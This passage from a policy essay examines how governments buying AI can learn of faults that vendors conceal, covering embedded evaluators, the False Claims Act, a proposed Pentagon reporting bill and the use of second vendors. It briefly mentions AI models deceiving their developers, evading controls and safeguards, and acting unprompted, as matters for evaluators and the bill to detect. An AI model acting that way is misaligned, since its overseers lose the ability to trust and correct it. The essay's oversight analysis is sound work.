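Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this unusual restriction from Apollo's announcement. The restriction stops gossip from appearing as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use of what staff say in conversation. That kind of evidence revealed the most in the state IT projects,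 where staff knew about problems that their reports left out.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but thinks it breaks that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

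METR's first results from Anthropic show that access can reveal useful information. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement, though not false, therefore left out an uncertainty that Anthropic had acknowledged privately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

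Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which the company said could help other AI developers move faster. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

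An evaluator helps an agency only if its findings reach the agency. Suppose an evaluator would find 60% of serious faults but could tell the buyer about only half of those. The chance that the buyer learns of a serious fault is then 30%, so hiding one costs the vendor $45 million on average, which again makes hiding more profitable than reporting. A government that spends hundreds of millions of dollars with a company has more leverage than a parliamentary committee. The government could require the unredacted report in the contract, and it already has staff cleared to read secrets.

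These evaluators also look for different faults from the ones most agencies worry about. They study whether a model deceives its developers or evades their controls, which matters a great deal for AI agents on a classified network, but they will not measure how often it misreads a handwritten claim. An agency needs its own tests for that, using cases hidden from the vendor. Such tests probably do more than anything else to raise the chance of discovering faults in ordinary tasks.

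There is also no established system for funding outside evaluators, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. A central fund like the one in Gujarat, with evaluators whom the vendor doesn't choose, would avoid this conflict of interest.

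### Punishing concealment

The main American penalty for deceiving a government buyer comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union Army. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. Unlike a fixed penalty, these damages can grow with the size of the order.

The Act also makes discovery more likely. An employee who knows of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of what it recovers, so a $60 million recovery could bring a whistleblower at least $9 million. In fiscal 2024, the Justice Department recovered more than $2.9 billion, including over $2.4 billion from cases that whistleblowers began. Most of the money came from health care, and the totals don't measure how much fraud the law deterred. But if the reward raised the chance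 of discovery in the base case from 20% to 35%, hiding the fault would cost $52.5 million and the vendor would do slightly better to disclose it, even if the penalty stayed the same.

For 19 years, staff at Sapa Profiles, an aluminium company in Oregon, altered the results of strength tests on metal that failed to meet customers' specifications. Some of it went into the nose cones of two NASA rockets, and the cones failed to open properly in 2009 and 2011. NASA lost two science satellites and put the cost at more than $700 million. Investigators traced the fraud only after both rockets had failed. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $46 million, about a fifteenth of NASA's loss, to resolve criminal charges and civil claims. A laboratory supervisor had already been sentenced to three years in prison.

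Software vendors can be liable too. In 2019, Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold video surveillance software to federal and state agencies despite knowing of serious security flaws. A contractor's employee had reported the flaws in 2008, and Cisco kept selling the software for years. Both the settlement and Cisco's sales of the product were small by the company's standards.

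The government has to prove that the vendor acted knowingly. This includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a vendor can't safely refuse to look at its own test results. Fraud is still difficult to prove for an error rate, because a vendor that claims 90% accuracy may be reporting a real test on easy cases. It is easier to prove for a strength test, which has one right result, and where an altered record is strong evidence of fraud.

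With a $200 million penalty, disclosure would be cheaper for the vendor only if the government proved that the vendor knew of the fault in at least three quarters of the cases it discovers. If it proved this in only one case in five, hiding a fault would cost the vendor $28 million on average, about half as much as disclosing it.

A buyer can also weaken its own case by continuing to pay. In 2016, the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* that a falsehood must be material, meaning roughly that it matters to the decision to pay. If the government knew that a supplier had broken a requirement and paid anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. An agency that commits early and keeps paying after its staff notice problems may therefore lose its best legal remedy. The agency is in a much stronger position if the contract sets a maximum error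 rate and makes payment depend on meeting it.

Penalties on companies do least when managers don't know about the fault. At Bradken, a foundry that made steel castings for US Navy submarines, a metallurgist falsified test results for about 30 years. Prosecutors said managers learned of it in 2017. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then misleadingly suggested they were not fraud, and it paid $10.9 million in 2020. A heavy penalty might have led Bradken to check its laboratory sooner, but it might also have made managers more afraid to admit what they found. To encourage reporting, the False Claims Act lets a court reduce damages from triple to double if a company reports its violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully.

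### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would create a regular duty to report. According to Vincent, the bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to describe their security practices, say who has access to their model weights, and report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted.

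The bill would give companies 72 hours to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

The certification may be the most useful part. Over a two-year contract, a company would sign about eight statements, and somebody would have to ask the engineers about faults before each one. If a fault emerged later, investigators could compare it with the latest statement, which would make it easier to prove that the company had known.

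Under the seven-day rule, a company can delay the deadline by investigating slowly, because the seven days start only when it decides that a problem is material. The rule also would not reassure a vendor that fears losing its order. It might work better if the government also promised not to cancel an order because of a fault that the vendor reported promptly.

The bill would exclude many suppliers, including small companies and those that sell only to civilian agencies. Even for large suppliers, coverage depends largely on whether the Pentagon measures a deal by its ceiling or by the money it has obligated. An ordinary rise in the error rate on routine paperwork might not count as a material vulnerability, so the bill would help more with stolen or misbehaving models than with unreliable ones.

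The bill's two deadlines come from a broader bill on military AI that Gillibrand proposed in June. According to her office, that bill would also have required senior written approval before the military used AI for purposes such as lethal targeting support. The Pentagon would have had to pass each report on to Congress within seven days (*Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section*, 2026). In July, Banks proposed a third bill, which would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about security threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). With that protection, companies might warn one another about attacks, as United could have warned TWA.

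The October bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Pentagon can negotiate the same deadlines and certifications into its next agreements without waiting for Congress.

### Staying able to act on bad news

A warning is of little use to an agency that has no alternative to the faulty system. The most direct remedy is to keep a second vendor, as the Air Force once did for fighter engines. In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the F-15 and F-16. The engine was prone to stalling. The Air Force thought the company was slow to fix it and paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 it gave GE about three quarters of the next year's order. Pratt & Whitney improved its engine, and the Air Force got better warranties.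 Everyone already knew about the stalling, so the case is evidence that a rival speeds up repairs but doesn't show whether it encourages vendors to disclose faults.

Hiring a second vendor may discourage the first from disclosing faults, because the agency can then drop the first more easily. The agency can counter this by running both systems on the same sample of cases, so that disagreements expose faults that neither vendor has reported. It could also guarantee each vendor a minimum share of the work as long as that vendor reports faults promptly.

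The cost of keeping a second vendor is often modest. Suppose the claims tool is worth $2 million a month and would take six months to replace if it failed, but only one month with a second vendor already on contract. The second vendor would then save five months, or $10 million, if the first one failed. If keeping it costs $1 million a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance of failure is above 10%. The two products have to be really different, though, because one bad update could disable both if the vendors rent the same underlying model.

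Warranties make the vendor pay for repairs, which gives it a reason to deny that anything is wrong. Charging the vendor less for faults it reports itself can help. In the earlier example of an order that the agency can't cancel, a vendor with a 20% chance of discovery expects to pay $14 million if it hides a fault, but $20 million for the repair if it discloses the fault. If the warranty charged it only half the repair cost of faults it reported itself, disclosing would cost it $10 million, which is less than it expects to pay for hiding the fault. The agency would pay the other half in exchange for learning of the fault early. The warranty also has to cover how the system performs in use, which the Sergeant York's warranty did not.

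When the government ends a standard contract for its own convenience, it pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs, but not the profit the vendor expected from the unfinished work. Under an other transaction agreement, officials have to negotiate the right to end the agreement on these terms. They should also ask for help moving to another supplier and for the agency's data in a format that others can read.

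A legal right to leave the contract would not have helped Canada's payroll department, because it had already cut the staff who ran the old system. An agency can test whether it could stop using its AI tool by switching the tool off for a day every few months and seeing whether the work still gets done. If it doesn't, the agency knows it could not act on a fault report, and it can start retraining staff before it receives one.
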